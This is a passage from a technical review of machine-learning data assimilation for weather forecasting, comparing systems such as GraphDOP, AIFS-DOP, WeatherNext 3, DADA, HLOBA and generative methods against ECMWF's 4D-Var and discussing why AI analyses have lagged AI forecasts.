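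In June 2025, ECMWF (2025) still listed many deficiencies compared with the IFS and AIFS. Boucher and colleagues later published scores against direct observations for June 2022 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. GraphDOP's 2-metre temperature forecasts started with an RMSE of 1.8°C, against 2.4°C for the IFS at the same resolution, and remained more accurate until day 4. Its 10-metre wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days. Higher up, the two systems were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better, especially for Z500 and 200 hPa wind.

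The comparison of surface scores favors GraphDOP. It learned to predict station readings, including their systematic differences from a grid-cell average, whereas the IFS forecasts were not corrected for those differences. Aardvark Weather was compared with corrected HRES forecasts, which is a harder test. GraphDOP's training also minimizes squared error, which favors smooth forecasts and may explain part of its advantage in wind at long lead times. Finally, June is an easy month to forecast. Errors were larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute to less predictable weather and a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow.

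### AIFS-DOP

GraphDOP's main weakness is that its errors grow faster than those of conventional systems. In June 2026, Ewan Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF published a different approach, AIFS-DOP. This version of AIFS was trained only on observations that the team had first put on a regular grid.

Boucher and colleagues presented an early version in April 2026. Its grid had a spacing of about 100 km, with empty cells marked as missing. The model received two six-hour grids and predicted the next one. Gridding discards detail, and the team called the remaining observations "very depleted", but the results were promising, especially in limiting error growth.

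The input grids have many gaps, but a forecast needs a complete state. AIFS-DOP builds one through what *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* calls "warm-up" cycles. In ECMWF's current set-up, the model steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, estimating the full state in each and carrying that estimate into the next. (*Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* gives the period as two days.) This running estimate serves much the same purpose as a background. Unlike the background in 4D-Var, it starts afresh for every forecast, so observations from before the first window have no influence.

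According to Rivera, AIFS-DOP learned from about 40 years of observations, twice as long as HealDA's training period. Gupta and colleagues consider more years the best remedy for HealDA's overfitting, though the older observations come from fewer and simpler instruments. In a one-year test spanning 2021 and 2022, AIFS-DOP's medium-range forecasts were competitive with those of the IFS on several measures, both at the surface and higher up, and did especially well in the tropics. Rivera stresses that the comparison used the IFS of that time and doesn't show that AIFS-DOP matches the present system or performs as well in every kind of weather. For example, a 100 km grid is far too coarse for the core of a tropical cyclone.

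The ECMWF team has also used AIFS-DOP to make a prototype reanalysis. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that it covers 1981 to 2022 at six-hour intervals, or about 61,000 states, and took one working day to produce. It reproduces the jet streams, storm tracks and El Niño, but differs more from ERA5 in some polar regions. Most of those years were probably also in the training data, so the match may be better than it would be for new weather. Still, the experiment shows that a model trained without analyses can produce one. Rivera points out that the observations still have to be interpreted, even though the conventional analysis is no longer a separate step.

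### Running on live observations

The published tests of all the AI systems in the earlier sections used archived data. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts*, published on 3 November 2026, describes an AI-DOP prototype that runs every day on observations as they arrive. One version has a grid of about 100 km and the other a grid of about 30 km, the same resolution as AIFS and ERA5. The prototype uses the same supply of observations as 4D-Var and processes them every ten minutes. In April, Boucher and colleagues reported that a forecast was ready ten minutes after the observation cut-off. ECMWF sees no fundamental obstacle to producing a new forecast every hour or even every half hour.

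The instruments are mostly the same types that HealDA uses. The important addition is infrared soundings from IASI and CrIS, and ECMWF plans to add microwave imagers soon. For radio occultation, the team has prepared data on the bending of the navigation signals, which is closer to the raw measurement than the temperature and humidity values that brought NOAA's background into HealDA. The prototype still uses winds from cloud tracking, so a trace of physics-based modelling probably remains in the input.

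Live data also contain errors that are usually removed from archives. Rivera recounts a case from ECMWF's article in which some buoys reported pressures that were far too low, and the AI-DOP forecast showed small depressions that did not exist. The team eliminated these false depressions by rejecting new observations that differed too much from an earlier AI-DOP forecast. 4D-Var makes the same check against its background, but HealDA has no equivalent.

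Missing data are a second problem. Observations may arrive late or a whole instrument may fail, and the forecast has to start with whatever has arrived. ECMWF found that losing large groups of observations can make AI-DOP's forecasts worse, though the effect depends on which information is lost.

New instruments are harder still, because a network has no past readings from them to learn from. The first of six second-generation Metop satellites, soon to be called Metop-D, went into orbit in August 2025. ECMWF's *Early exploitation of EUMETSAT’s Metop-D satellite* (2026) reports that the satellite's data were already improving forecasts by November 2026. A physics-based system can calculate what a new sensor should measure before the sensor has sent any data. AI-DOP would need training on real readings, simulated ones, or those of a sufficiently similar older instrument.

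Another difficulty with GraphDOP is that it predicts observations at specific locations, and nobody knows exactly where future aircraft or buoys will report from. The locations are on record during training, but in live use the team has to choose them. AIFS-DOP largely avoids this problem by using a fixed grid.

Rivera reports that the prototype satisfactorily forecast Storm Boelo, on 24 and 25 October 2026, three days ahead, including its structure, winds and inflow of mild air. One storm is no substitute for systematic scores, and the prototype remains experimental.

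### WeatherNext 3 adds satellite images to an analysis

ECMWF named a hybrid of AIFS and observations as an alternative in case AI-DOP fell short. WeatherNext 3 is a hybrid of this kind and already runs operationally. According to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), the model takes in two states six hours apart from ECMWF's HRES system and 12 images, one per hour, combined from several geostationary satellites, which stay above fixed points on the equator. The images have 11 channels in infrared and visible light and are the only raw observations the model receives. Weather station readings, rainfall estimates and tropical cyclone records served only as training targets, so the model predicts them but does not take them as input.

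WeatherNext 3 therefore depends on 4D-Var as much as earlier AI models do, but the images make up for the age of the analysis. Rasp and colleagues calculate that the newest available global analysis always describes the atmosphere as it was 6 to 12 hours ago, whereas the images are about an hour old. At 14 UTC, for example, the latest HRES analysis is for 06 UTC. The model takes the two-hour HRES forecast from that analysis, valid at 08 UTC, and adds the images from 08 to 13 UTC. It can repeat this every hour.

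Rasp and colleagues compared the same model started every hour and every six hours. The hourly version's latest forecast was on average about three hours newer, and its rainfall forecasts gained two to three hours of lead time, mainly in the early part of the forecast. Both versions used the same analyses, so most of the gain probably comes from the newer images. If so, the images improved the rainfall forecast almost as much as a new analysis every hour would have. The result applies only to rain, which geostationary images are well suited to predicting because they show clouds and water vapour directly.

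The images' effect on other variables is less clear. WeatherNext 3 beat its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, by roughly 5% on upper-air variables, or about six hours of lead time. The improvement was particularly large for humidity in the middle and upper atmosphere, which Rasp and colleagues read as a hint that the images contributed. But the new model is also bigger, and its training data go back to 1959 instead of 1979, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

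Using observations as training targets had a more obvious effect. At airport stations not used in training, WeatherNext 3's CRPS for 2-metre temperature at short lead times was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. For rainfall, the largest reduction was 60% when forecasts were scored against the satellite product IMERG, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. IMERG was one of the training targets, so the radar and gauge figures are a better guide.

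WeatherNext 3 also beat the ensemble version of AIFS by about 10% on upper-air variables during the first forecast week, in a short test on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Both systems start from ECMWF's analyses, so the leading AI forecasts still depend on conventional data assimilation.

### What happens where nobody measures

WeatherNext 3 also provides some of the best evidence of the weakness of learning from observations alone. When Rasp and colleagues trained it to predict station readings, they found strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. They then added 2,000 random locations per hour to the training data, with temperatures and humidities interpolated from ERA5 or HRES. This greatly reduced the biases without worsening scores at the stations held out from training.

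Those held-out stations were a random sample of the network, so they mostly lay in well-observed regions and were a poor test of the empty ones. Any score against direct measurements has this limitation, including GraphDOP's. AI-DOP also can't use the same remedy without giving up its independence from analyses. It has to rely on satellites, which cover remote regions but respond only indirectly to temperature and hardly at all to some other quantities. For example, forecasters want to know where air is rising inside a storm, but few instruments routinely measure vertical motion. WeatherNext 3 can learn it from ERA5. Rivera expects that some such diagnostics could be calculated from AI-DOP's predicted fields, and asks how reliable they would be.

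In return, AI-DOP avoids the errors of ERA5's forecast model. It is hard to tell whether its own errors are smaller, because every available reference, whether ERA5 or station readings, favours systems trained to predict it. Where AIFS-DOP and ERA5 disagree near the poles, there are few independent measurements to show which is closer to the truth. Gupta and colleagues' method of starting one forecast model from several analyses doesn't work for GraphDOP, since no other model can use its latent state. It could work for AIFS-DOP's gridded fields, if they include all the variables that the forecast model needs.

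Speed may matter more to users than this uncertainty. If observations take about an hour to arrive and AI-DOP takes ten minutes, its starting state is at least five hours newer than the latest conventional analysis. Its forecast for tomorrow afternoon could then be as good as the latest one available from the IFS, even if AI-DOP is less accurate by the equivalent of up to five hours of lead time.

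## AI methods that correct a first guess

AI-DOP does not use the conventional division into background, observation operator and analysis. Other methods keep most of that structure and replace only some of its parts with neural networks. An AI forecast model can replace the physics-based one, a trained network can replace the observation operator, and a network that generates realistic weather maps can replace the background.

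### DADA: fitting an analysis to a forecast model

Seo and colleagues designed Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation (DADA) for people who have an AI model trained on ERA5 but must start it from some other analysis. To produce an analysis for a time T, DADA goes through five steps:

1. It takes an existing analysis for six hours before T, from the American GFS or from HealDA, and adds a perturbation. The perturbation has one adjustable number for every variable at every grid point, and all of them start at zero.
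2. The user's AI forecast model runs from this state to T, and then for another six hours to T+6.
3. A learned observation operator computes what the instruments should have measured at both times, and DADA compares the results with the real measurements.
4. Backpropagation shows how each number in the perturbation affects the misfit, and DADA changes each one slightly to reduce it.
5. DADA repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done 100 rounds. The forecast model's state at T is then the analysis.

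The forecast model and the observation operator stay frozen. DADA minimizes the average squared misfit at the two times, which resembles the observation term of the 4D-Var cost function. No background term penalizes large departures from the original analysis, but the short search limits them. Each round moves a value by about 0.002 standard deviations, so 100 rounds can move it by roughly 0.2 standard deviations at most, or about 4°C for temperature at 2 metres.

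Seo and colleagues trained the observation operator on ERA5 states paired with real observations from 2020 and 2021. For direct measurements of temperature, humidity, wind and pressure, the operator first calculates a value from the nearby grid points, and its network learns only the remaining difference. For the ATMS sounder and radio occultation, the network predicts the whole reading. DADA uses only three of the 21 ATMS channels tested. The operator predicts those three to within about 0.14–0.24°C, but its errors reach 5.8°C for channels that respond to air high in the stratosphere, probably because the forecast models have no levels above 50 hPa. Each forecast model needs its own operator because the models use different variables.

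The main test used real observations and 24 start dates, at 06 UTC on the 1st and 15th of each month in 2023. It covered five forecast models (Aurora, FengWu, GraphCast, AIFS and a ten-member FourCastNet3 ensemble). DADA brought the forecasts closer to those started from ERA5 in all five models. The table gives Aurora's Z500 errors in metres of height.

| Aurora started from | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 9 |
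|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 6.0 | 17.7 | 61.3 | 79.1 |
| GFS | 12.2 | 24.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 |
| GFS with DADA, observations at T only | 9.2 | 22.4 | 65.2 | 85.2 |
| GFS with DADA, observations at T and T+6 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 62.5 | 81.8 |
| HealDA | 10.4 | 23.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| HealDA with DADA, observations at T and T+6 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 60.7 | 80.6 |

After DADA's adjustment, one-day forecasts from HealDA are better than those from ERA5. But DADA has the advantage of later observations, some perhaps from as late as 15 UTC, whereas ERA5's state for 06 UTC uses none from after 09 UTC.

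A real-time user would have to wait six hours for those later observations. Interpolating between the GFS figures suggests that the full version of DADA gains 17–21 hours of lead time on day 3, while the version without the later observations gains 7–10 hours. The later observations therefore add more lead time on day 3 than the wait takes away. By day 7, the full version's gain is only 6–9 hours, so the wait cancels most or all of it.

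In another experiment, Seo and colleagues replaced the observations with ERA5 values at 1% of the grid points. Aurora's one-day forecast error when starting from the GFS background then fell to 5.2 metres, compared with 6.0 when starting from ERA5. ERA5 already matches the training data, so removing a mismatch can't explain the improvement over ERA5. The extra gain could come from the information from T+6, or from an adjustment that compensates for Aurora's own errors.

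Seo and colleagues also tested DADA with the ERA5 average for the same month and hour over 1990–2019 as the background, which contained no information about the day's weather. DADA substantially reduced Aurora's errors at all lead times from one to ten days, but the forecasts remained worse than those started from ERA5. They conclude that a short window of observations can't fully replace the information in a good background. If this test also used 100 rounds, the limit on how far each number can move probably hindered the correction too.

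Seo and colleagues used synthetic observations to test whether DADA responds sensibly to its input. They took 500 hPa temperatures from ERA5 at scattered points over the Tibetan Plateau and shifted them by up to 5°C in either direction. The analysis warmed or cooled roughly in proportion, including at points on the plateau without a synthetic observation. Outside the region, the typical change stayed below about 0.08°C. The differences weakened during the ten-day forecasts but kept their sign.

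At small scales, DADA's analyses have about 45–58% more energy than ERA5 in wind and Z500, a side effect that needs more study. Seo and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that DADA does not lower its errors by smoothing, but some of the excess is probably noise. They describe DADA as a layer between existing analysis systems and AI forecast models, and say that it does not replace the analysis systems. It still needs an analysis from another system as a background.

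### Finding the best starting state in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran a similar search using two weeks of later weather instead of a few hours. They started a one-degree version of GraphCast from ERA5 at 732 times in 2020, compared each forecast with the ERA5 states that followed, and used backpropagation to adjust the starting state. Fitting 14 days at once is difficult, so they began with two days and lengthened the window by three days at a time.

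The adjusted states cut the mean squared error of ten-day forecasts by 86% on average (about 63% in RMSE) and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim extended the window to 32 days with higher numerical precision. The Z500 correlation score then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. The states cannot be adjusted this way in real time, because the search requires data on the weather being forecast.

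Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting individual weather systems at about two weeks, because tiny errors grow quickly and spread to larger scales. Vonich and Hakim argued that the large-scale flow must be predictable for longer, since otherwise no starting state could produce a good 30-day forecast.

The search may have steered the model instead of correcting its starting state. GraphCast's errors double about once a day in the study's own experiments, so a small change at the start can have a very large effect weeks later. Because the search can adjust millions of numbers, it may find a starting state that makes the forecast match what was observed, even if the atmosphere did not start in that state. The longest forecasts needed extra precision, which shows how finely the search had to tune them.

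Some features of the adjustments look physical. They were about as large as typical analysis errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other studies have found to be too weak in ERA5. But adding the average adjustment to every ERA5 state reduced the forecast error by only 1–2%, so most of the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

When Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from the states they had optimized for GraphCast, its mean squared error fell by at most 21%, on day 4. GraphCast's own error fell by 62% at the same lead time. Part of the gap exists because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two input states and works on a finer grid. Much of it is probably because the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults.

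Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the ERA5 starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they fitted a small correction to the model's weights. This reduced the forecast error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. One therefore cannot tell from a close fit to later weather whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

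To separate the two, they let the search change the starting state only if the change also improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast. Otherwise, the search could change only GraphCast's weights. With this rule, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's Z500 error by 31%, compared with 79% without it, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 14%. The changes that passed this test are more likely to be real corrections, although both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some of its errors.

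Vonich and Hakim now say these results make their earlier conclusion about predictability less certain, because they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. The same uncertainty applies to DADA, which fits each analysis to one particular forecast model. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants good forecasts from that model, but the analysis may describe the atmosphere less accurately than its forecast scores suggest.

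### HLOBA: assimilation in a compressed space

DADA and 4D-Var both run a forecast model many times for each analysis. HLOBA, which Fan, Nathaniel and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Hybrid-Ensemble Atmospheric Data Assimilation in Latent Space*, introduced in March, avoids the search by first compressing the atmosphere. An *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained to compress data and restore them, reduces a global state of 2.3 million numbers to about 141,000. Another network converts the observations into the same compressed form. HLOBA then combines each compressed number from the background, z_b, with its counterpart from the observations, z_o:

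z_a = z_b + B/(B + R) × (z_o − z_b)

This is the formula from the thermometer example, where B was 4 and R was 1. HLOBA can apply it to each compressed number separately because their errors are nearly uncorrelated. On an ordinary grid, 4D-Var needs the covariance matrix to link errors in different quantities and places. In HLOBA, the autoencoder has learned those links, so a change in one compressed number becomes a consistent pattern of temperature, wind and pressure when the decoder restores the full state.

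HLOBA estimates the variances B and R partly from a few forecasts (three are enough) that started at different times but apply to the same moment. In their tests, Fan and colleagues found that this small ensemble helped mainly with R, the uncertainty of the state inferred from observations. The estimate of B came mostly from long-term statistics.

The HLOBA team ran the system twice in a continuous cycle through 2017. The first run used synthetic observations, sampled from ERA5 at the locations of real weather stations and balloons. HLOBA's analysis error was 15.9% lower than that of a 4D-Var system, and its five-day forecast error was 9.2% lower. The second run used real station and balloon data. HLOBA's error at measurements the team had withheld was 14.9% lower than that of 4D-Var, but its five-day forecast error was only 0.5% lower. The 4D-Var system was the team's own version, which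 used an AI forecast model on a 1.4-degree grid and is far simpler than ECMWF's.

HLOBA took about one second to process each set of observations, while the 4D-Var system took more than 20 seconds and used five times as much memory. HLOBA also estimates its own errors, but these estimates are only rough for a single analysis. In the synthetic test, the correlation between estimated and actual errors was 0.42 at individual times and 0.94 for monthly averages.

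HLOBA agreed better than ERA5 with the withheld real measurements for 34 of 69 variables. Fan and colleagues warn that HLOBA's analyses may follow the observations too closely, which could leave them somewhat out of balance. ERA5 was clearly better for temperature higher in the atmosphere, where it benefits from satellite soundings that HLOBA did not have. Adding them would take considerable work because the observation network learns from simulated readings, and satellite readings are harder to simulate than thermometer readings.

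Fan and colleagues also criticize networks that produce an analysis directly, saying that they typically need joint tuning with a forecast model to be accurate and stable. HealDA is a counterexample. Gupta and colleagues trained it separately from any forecast model, and three unmodified forecast models still lost less than a day of lead time when started from its analyses. The criticism fits systems that work in a cycle, where the forecast model's errors return in the next background and the analysis network has to learn to correct them. HealDA uses no background, so it avoids this feedback.

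Their criticism that such networks handle missing data badly also applies poorly to HealDA, which handled outages of some sounders well. But they are right that a network like HealDA gives no estimate of its uncertainty.

### Generating a state that fits the observations

Score-based assimilation uses a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from weather maps. If it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it ends with a realistic map of weather that never happened. To turn this into data assimilation, the method also pushes the map towards the observations at every step:

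∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is the partly noisy map and y the observations. The diffusion model provides the first term on the right, called the *score*, which points towards more realistic weather. It plays the same role as the background term in the 4D-Var cost function. The second term points towards a better fit with the observations. Starting again from different noise gives another possible state, so the method can produce an ensemble.

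The diffusion model is trained only on complete weather maps, so using a new instrument requires an observation operator but no retraining. HealDA would need training on past readings from that instrument.

Manshausen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Data Assimilation of Sparse Weather Station Observations at Kilometer Scales*, tested the method with real observations over Oklahoma. They trained a diffusion model on four years of American regional analyses of wind and rain on a 3 km grid. Given readings from 40 weather stations, the model produced maps whose errors at other stations were about 10% lower than those of the regional analysis. One map took ten seconds on a single GPU. The ensemble had too little spread, so it understated the uncertainty.

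Gupta and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the global versions of this method had used only synthetic observations. They attributed the slow progress to the difficulty of simulating realistic satellite readings from a model state, and to the method's many approximations and settings.

Soon afterwards, *FlowDA* (Cheng and Zhu, 2026) presented a global system with the same limitation. The system uses *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion that needs fewer steps. FlowDA starts from the background rather than from noise, and moves it towards the analysis in 32 small steps. A version of Aurora retrained for this task calculates the direction of each step from the current state and the observations.

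Cheng and Zhu took their observations from 1,000 to 40,000 ERA5 grid points and assumed that each point supplied all 69 variables. In a test on one date in January 2022, the background was a two-day forecast with a Z500 error of 128 m²/s². FlowDA reduced this error to 52 with 1,000 points and to 15 with 40,000. The corresponding errors for DiffDA, an earlier diffusion system, were 90 and 20, although it started from a better background. FlowDA's fastest version took about two minutes, compared with 15 minutes for DiffDA.

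FlowDA's error of 15 is not comparable with the 26 of ECMWF's analyses, because its observations were exact copies of the reference and gave every variable at each point. Many real observations, such as satellite soundings, do not measure these variables directly. When Cheng and Zhu added strong random noise, equivalent to about 4°C for temperature at 2 metres, the error with 40,000 points more than doubled but remained far below that of the background.

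### A comparison on real weather stations

In October, Huang, Yang and colleagues compared several of these methods under equal conditions in *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026). They used real readings of wind, temperature and dew point from 11,849 stations across the United States, taken at 360 different hours in 2023. Each method received the readings from 70% of the stations and was tested on how well it estimated those at another 15%. The remaining stations were used for tuning. The table shows how much each method reduced ERA5's error at the test stations, first with the full network and then with a random selection of 1,000 stations.

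| Method | Full network | 1,000 stations |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Var | 33.3% | 13.8% |
| 3D-Var in a compressed space | 33.3–33.5% | 15.0–15.2% |
| Score-based diffusion | 35.4% | 21.5% |
| Flow matching | 35.7% | 21.7% |
| Flow matching with simplified gradient | 32.2% | 7.6% |

The best generative methods beat 3D-Var without using a background, even though 3D-Var's background was the ERA5 state for the same hour. Their advantage grew when there were fewer stations. However, the 3D-Var system was basic, with the same smooth error correlations everywhere and no links between variables, and an operational system would probably have done better. 3D-Var was much faster, taking four minutes to produce all 360 analyses, compared with about four hours for diffusion and more than six for flow matching.

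The last row of the table shows what the generator contributes. In the full method, backpropagation through the network spreads each station's correction to the surrounding area, in patterns the network learned from ERA5. This step has the same role as the covariance matrix B. The simplified version omits it, so each reading directly changes only the nearest grid cells. With 1,000 stations, the simplified version fitted the readings it received better than any other method, but its temperatures and dew points at the test stations were less accurate than ERA5's.

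Compression, the idea behind HLOBA, made little difference to 3D-Var with the full network and helped slightly with 1,000 stations. This is weak evidence against HLOBA, because the benchmark covers only four quantities near the ground and omits the links between wind, pressure and temperature through the depth of the atmosphere, which an autoencoder might capture best. Huang and colleagues also did not run any forecasts from the analyses.

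The generative methods did worst far from any station. In the test with 1,000 stations, their temperatures and dew points were less accurate than ERA5's more than about 150 km from a station, while 3D-Var kept the ERA5 values there. Without observations nearby, a generator can only produce weather that is plausible for the region, and a plausible temperature may be several degrees from the real one. Huang and colleagues suggest giving the generator ERA5 as an additional input. ERA5 is not available in real time, so the input would have to be a recent forecast, which conventional data assimilation uses as its background.

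## Why AI has been slower to replace data assimilation than forecasting

AI models overtook physics-based models at forecasting between 2022 and 2025, but in late 2026 ECMWF and NOAA still produce their analyses with conventional data assimilation. Much of the delay is because usable observation archives arrived late. The remaining gap in accuracy is probably due more to overfitting and to AI systems using a narrower range of observations. Weather services also have requirements that accuracy scores don't measure.

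The table compares ECMWF's 4D-Var with the main AI systems that work out a starting state from observations.

| System | Observations | Background | Training target | Output | Grid spacing | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's 4D-Var | About 90 satellite instruments, stations, ships, balloons, aircraft | Yes | None | Main analysis and ensemble | 9 km (main analysis) | Operational since 1997 |
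| HealDA | Microwave sounders, radio occultation, satellite winds, stations, balloons, aircraft | No | ERA5 | One state | 100 km | Public model, tested on past data |
| Aardvark Weather | Microwave and infrared sounders, stations, ships, balloons | No | ERA5, then station readings | One state | 170 km | Tested on past data |
| FuXi Weather | Microwave sounders, radio occultation | Yes | ERA5 | One state | 28 km | Tested on past data |
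| XiChen | Satellite and conventional | Yes | ERA5 | One state | 160 km | Tested on past data |
| Huracan | Microwave and infrared sounders, geostationary images, radio occultation, stations, balloons | Yes | ERA5 | 48 states | 110 km | Tested on past data |
| HLOBA | Stations, balloons | Yes | ERA5 | One state with an error estimate | 160 km | Tested on past data |
| AI-DOP prototype | Microwave and infrared sounders, radio occultation, satellite winds, stations, ships, balloons, aircraft | No, but steps through 30 hours of observations | Later observations | One state | 100 km and 30 km | Experimental, runs daily |

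WeatherNext 3 and DADA are not included because both start from an existing analysis. FuXi Weather's successor, FuXiWeather2, also uses a background, but it adds infrared soundings and was trained on direct measurements as well as ERA5.

### Past observations were hard to use

The developers of AI forecast models could start from ERA5, which has the same variables at every grid point for every hour. Data assimilation also needs observations, which come from many instruments, each with its own format, channels and years of service. Boucher and colleagues list about 60 separate training datasets that ECMWF's researchers had built by January 2026. Some covered a single instrument on one satellite, while others covered all the world's buoys. The team had not yet used all of them in training.

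Most of the work was extracting the observation records from operational archives, converting them and checking them. The amount of data was not the difficulty. ECMWF's *An update on AI-DOP* put the collection in 2025 at 250 billion observations in 2.5 terabytes, compared with more than 6,000 terabytes for ERA5.

Many researchers avoided this work by treating points from ERA5 as observations. According to Huang and colleagues, most studies of generative data assimilation sample 1–5% of the grid points. Real weather stations are harder to use because they lie between grid points, are unevenly distributed, and have systematic errors from their surroundings and ageing sensors. A method that works on sampled ERA5 points may therefore fail on real data.

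Two American archives made real observations much easier to obtain. NOAA's UFS (Unified Forecast System) Replay archive holds many of the observations that the agency's operational systems use, stored in netCDF, a format that ordinary scientific software can read. Gupta and colleagues, who built HealDA on this archive, call it convenient and comprehensive. The NOAA-NASA Joint Archive combines observations that the two agencies prepared for reanalysis, going back to 1979. Its original files use a compact format that weather services developed for exchanging data, but the company Brightband has converted part of the archive into tables for machine learning. With either archive, a small team can train an analysis network without first collecting data from dozens of agencies.

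Because HealDA used UFS Replay, its satellite data also had gaps, and some of its inputs came from NOAA's own background. An archive from a conventional assimilation system can easily contain some of that system's output.

Poor access to data could explain why AI data assimilation arrived later than AI forecasting. Aardvark Weather and FuXi Weather appeared in 2024, two years after the forecasting model FourCastNet, and HealDA followed once its developers had a ready-made archive. Data access explains the remaining gap in accuracy less well. HealDA trained on 22 years of real observations and is still well behind ECMWF, while FuXiWeather2 trained on only about five years of data and produced better analyses than the American GFS on most variables.

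### Few independent examples

Twenty years of data give an analysis network only about 7,300 independent training examples, and HealDA and Huracan both overfitted. Using a background (a short-range forecast that the observations correct) should ease this shortage, but HealDA doesn't use one and its analyses are still more accurate than those of FuXi Weather and XiChen, which do. This is only weak evidence against the shortage as an explanation for AI's slower progress, because HealDA uses more observations than FuXi Weather, and that could easily outweigh the benefit of a background.

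AIFS-DOP, which learned from about 40 years of observations, offers some evidence that training on more years helps. Upper-level wind is one of HealDA's weakest fields, but Meteorological Technology International reports that the upper-level winds in AIFS-DOP's prototype reanalysis were about as close to independent observations as ERA5's at the same resolution. However, AIFS-DOP may have done well partly because it had memorized weather from its training years. The reanalysis was also too humid in dry regions such as the poles and the stratosphere, and its winds varied too little at small scales.

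GraphDOP is a counterexample, since it matched the IFS in the upper air for the first day or so after training on only 10 to 20 years of observations. But those scores are weak evidence of its accuracy on the large-scale state over the oceans, where there are few direct measurements.

### Learning from ERA5

Forecast models also learned from ERA5 and later beat the IFS. Training on ERA5 is less useful for data assimilation because the target adds less information.

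An AI forecast model receives the state at noon and learns to predict the ERA5 state at 6 p.m. 4D-Var has corrected that later state with observations made after noon, which the IFS could not have used in a forecast from noon, so the network can learn where a physics-based forecast would have gone wrong. An analysis network receives the observations around noon and learns to reproduce the ERA5 state at noon. 4D-Var computed that state from many of the same observations, plus others that the network doesn't have, so the network is trained to match the conventional system's estimate, including its errors.

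A network can filter out only some of these errors. Suppose ERA5's temperature in a mountain valley is always 2°C too high and also has random errors of about 1°C, for a typical error of √(2² + 1²) = 2.2°C. If nothing in the observations predicts the random errors, they average out in training. The constant error is in every example, so the network learns it, and its own error cannot fall below 2°C. Huang and colleagues explain that conventional data assimilation treats the background as unbiased, so the forecast model's systematic errors remain in the reanalysis wherever there are too few observations to correct them.

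In *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026) used forecast models at NOAA to show that a better target can raise this limit. They trained two nearly identical networks, one only on GFS data and the other, Nested-EAGLE, on data from NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) over the contiguous United States and GFS data elsewhere. The HRRR's analyses are more detailed, are updated more often and draw on more American weather stations. Near the ground, they are 30–48% closer to station readings than the GFS analyses.

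Over the United States, Nested-EAGLE's 90-hour forecasts of 2-metre temperature were about as accurate as the other network's 24-hour forecasts. Over Europe, where both networks were trained on GFS data, there was no significant difference.

Smith and colleagues then swapped the starting states. When Nested-EAGLE started from the GFS alone, its wind forecasts recovered their full accuracy within the first six-hour step, and its temperature forecasts recovered most of theirs soon after. When the other network started from the better HRRR state, it lost the benefit almost at once. Nested-EAGLE had learned to remove errors from a poorer analysis because its training data contained a better one. The gain was mostly near the surface. At 500 hPa, the two networks and the GFS had similar errors.

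No global analysis improves on ERA5 as much as the HRRR improves on the GFS near the ground, so developers of global systems need other sources of information. One source is direct measurements, used as additional training targets, which probably helped FuXiWeather2 beat ERA5 near the ground. Gupta and colleagues suggest another, an accurate simulator of satellite readings, which adds knowledge of how radiation passes through the air. If the network perfectly matches ERA5 where ERA5 has the wrong temperature, the simulated reading will differ from the real one, and training can penalize that difference.

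This limit will matter more as AI analyses improve, but most current AI systems are still too far from ERA5 for it to explain their errors. FourCastNet3 makes better forecasts from ERA5 than from HealDA, so a network that reproduced ERA5 exactly, within minutes of the observations, would be a large improvement. GraphDOP, which doesn't learn from a reanalysis, is also still less accurate than the IFS in the upper air.

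### The standard set by existing systems

Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour gain in lead time with about a decade of conventional development. ECMWF gained 1.3 days between 2002 and 2022, which suggests that each day takes about 15 years. HealDA trails ECMWF's ensemble by up to a day, equivalent to perhaps 10 to 15 years of conventional development.

Part of ECMWF's lead comes from its data. According to *GraphDOP*, 4D-Var uses over 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle. HealDA uses about 10 million in 24 hours, with no infrared soundings. Running 4D-Var on only HealDA's observations would show how much of the gap comes from the missing data and how much from the method.

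Physics-based forecast models also had decades of development behind them, yet AI overtook them within a few years, so the strength of existing data assimilation systems can't fully explain the delay. AI analyses have also improved quickly. Their Z500 error fell from about 80 m²/s² for FuXi Weather in 2024 to 46.6 m²/s² for HealDA in January 2026. If errors double every day, this reduction is equivalent to about 19 hours of lead time, although the two tests used different years and grids.

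The GFS is easier to beat than ECMWF's system, and HealDA and FuXiWeather2 have roughly matched or beaten GFS analyses. But NOAA still uses conventional data assimilation. The AI results come from archived data, and a weather service has to consider more than average accuracy.

### Uncertainty, continuity and fault-finding

A weather service needs a range of starting states to estimate the uncertainty of its forecasts. ECMWF's AI ensemble gets them from the physics-based system, the IFS. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), the ensemble's members all start from the same state during training but from varied IFS states in operation. Rasp and colleagues count 50 varied states plus one unperturbed state.

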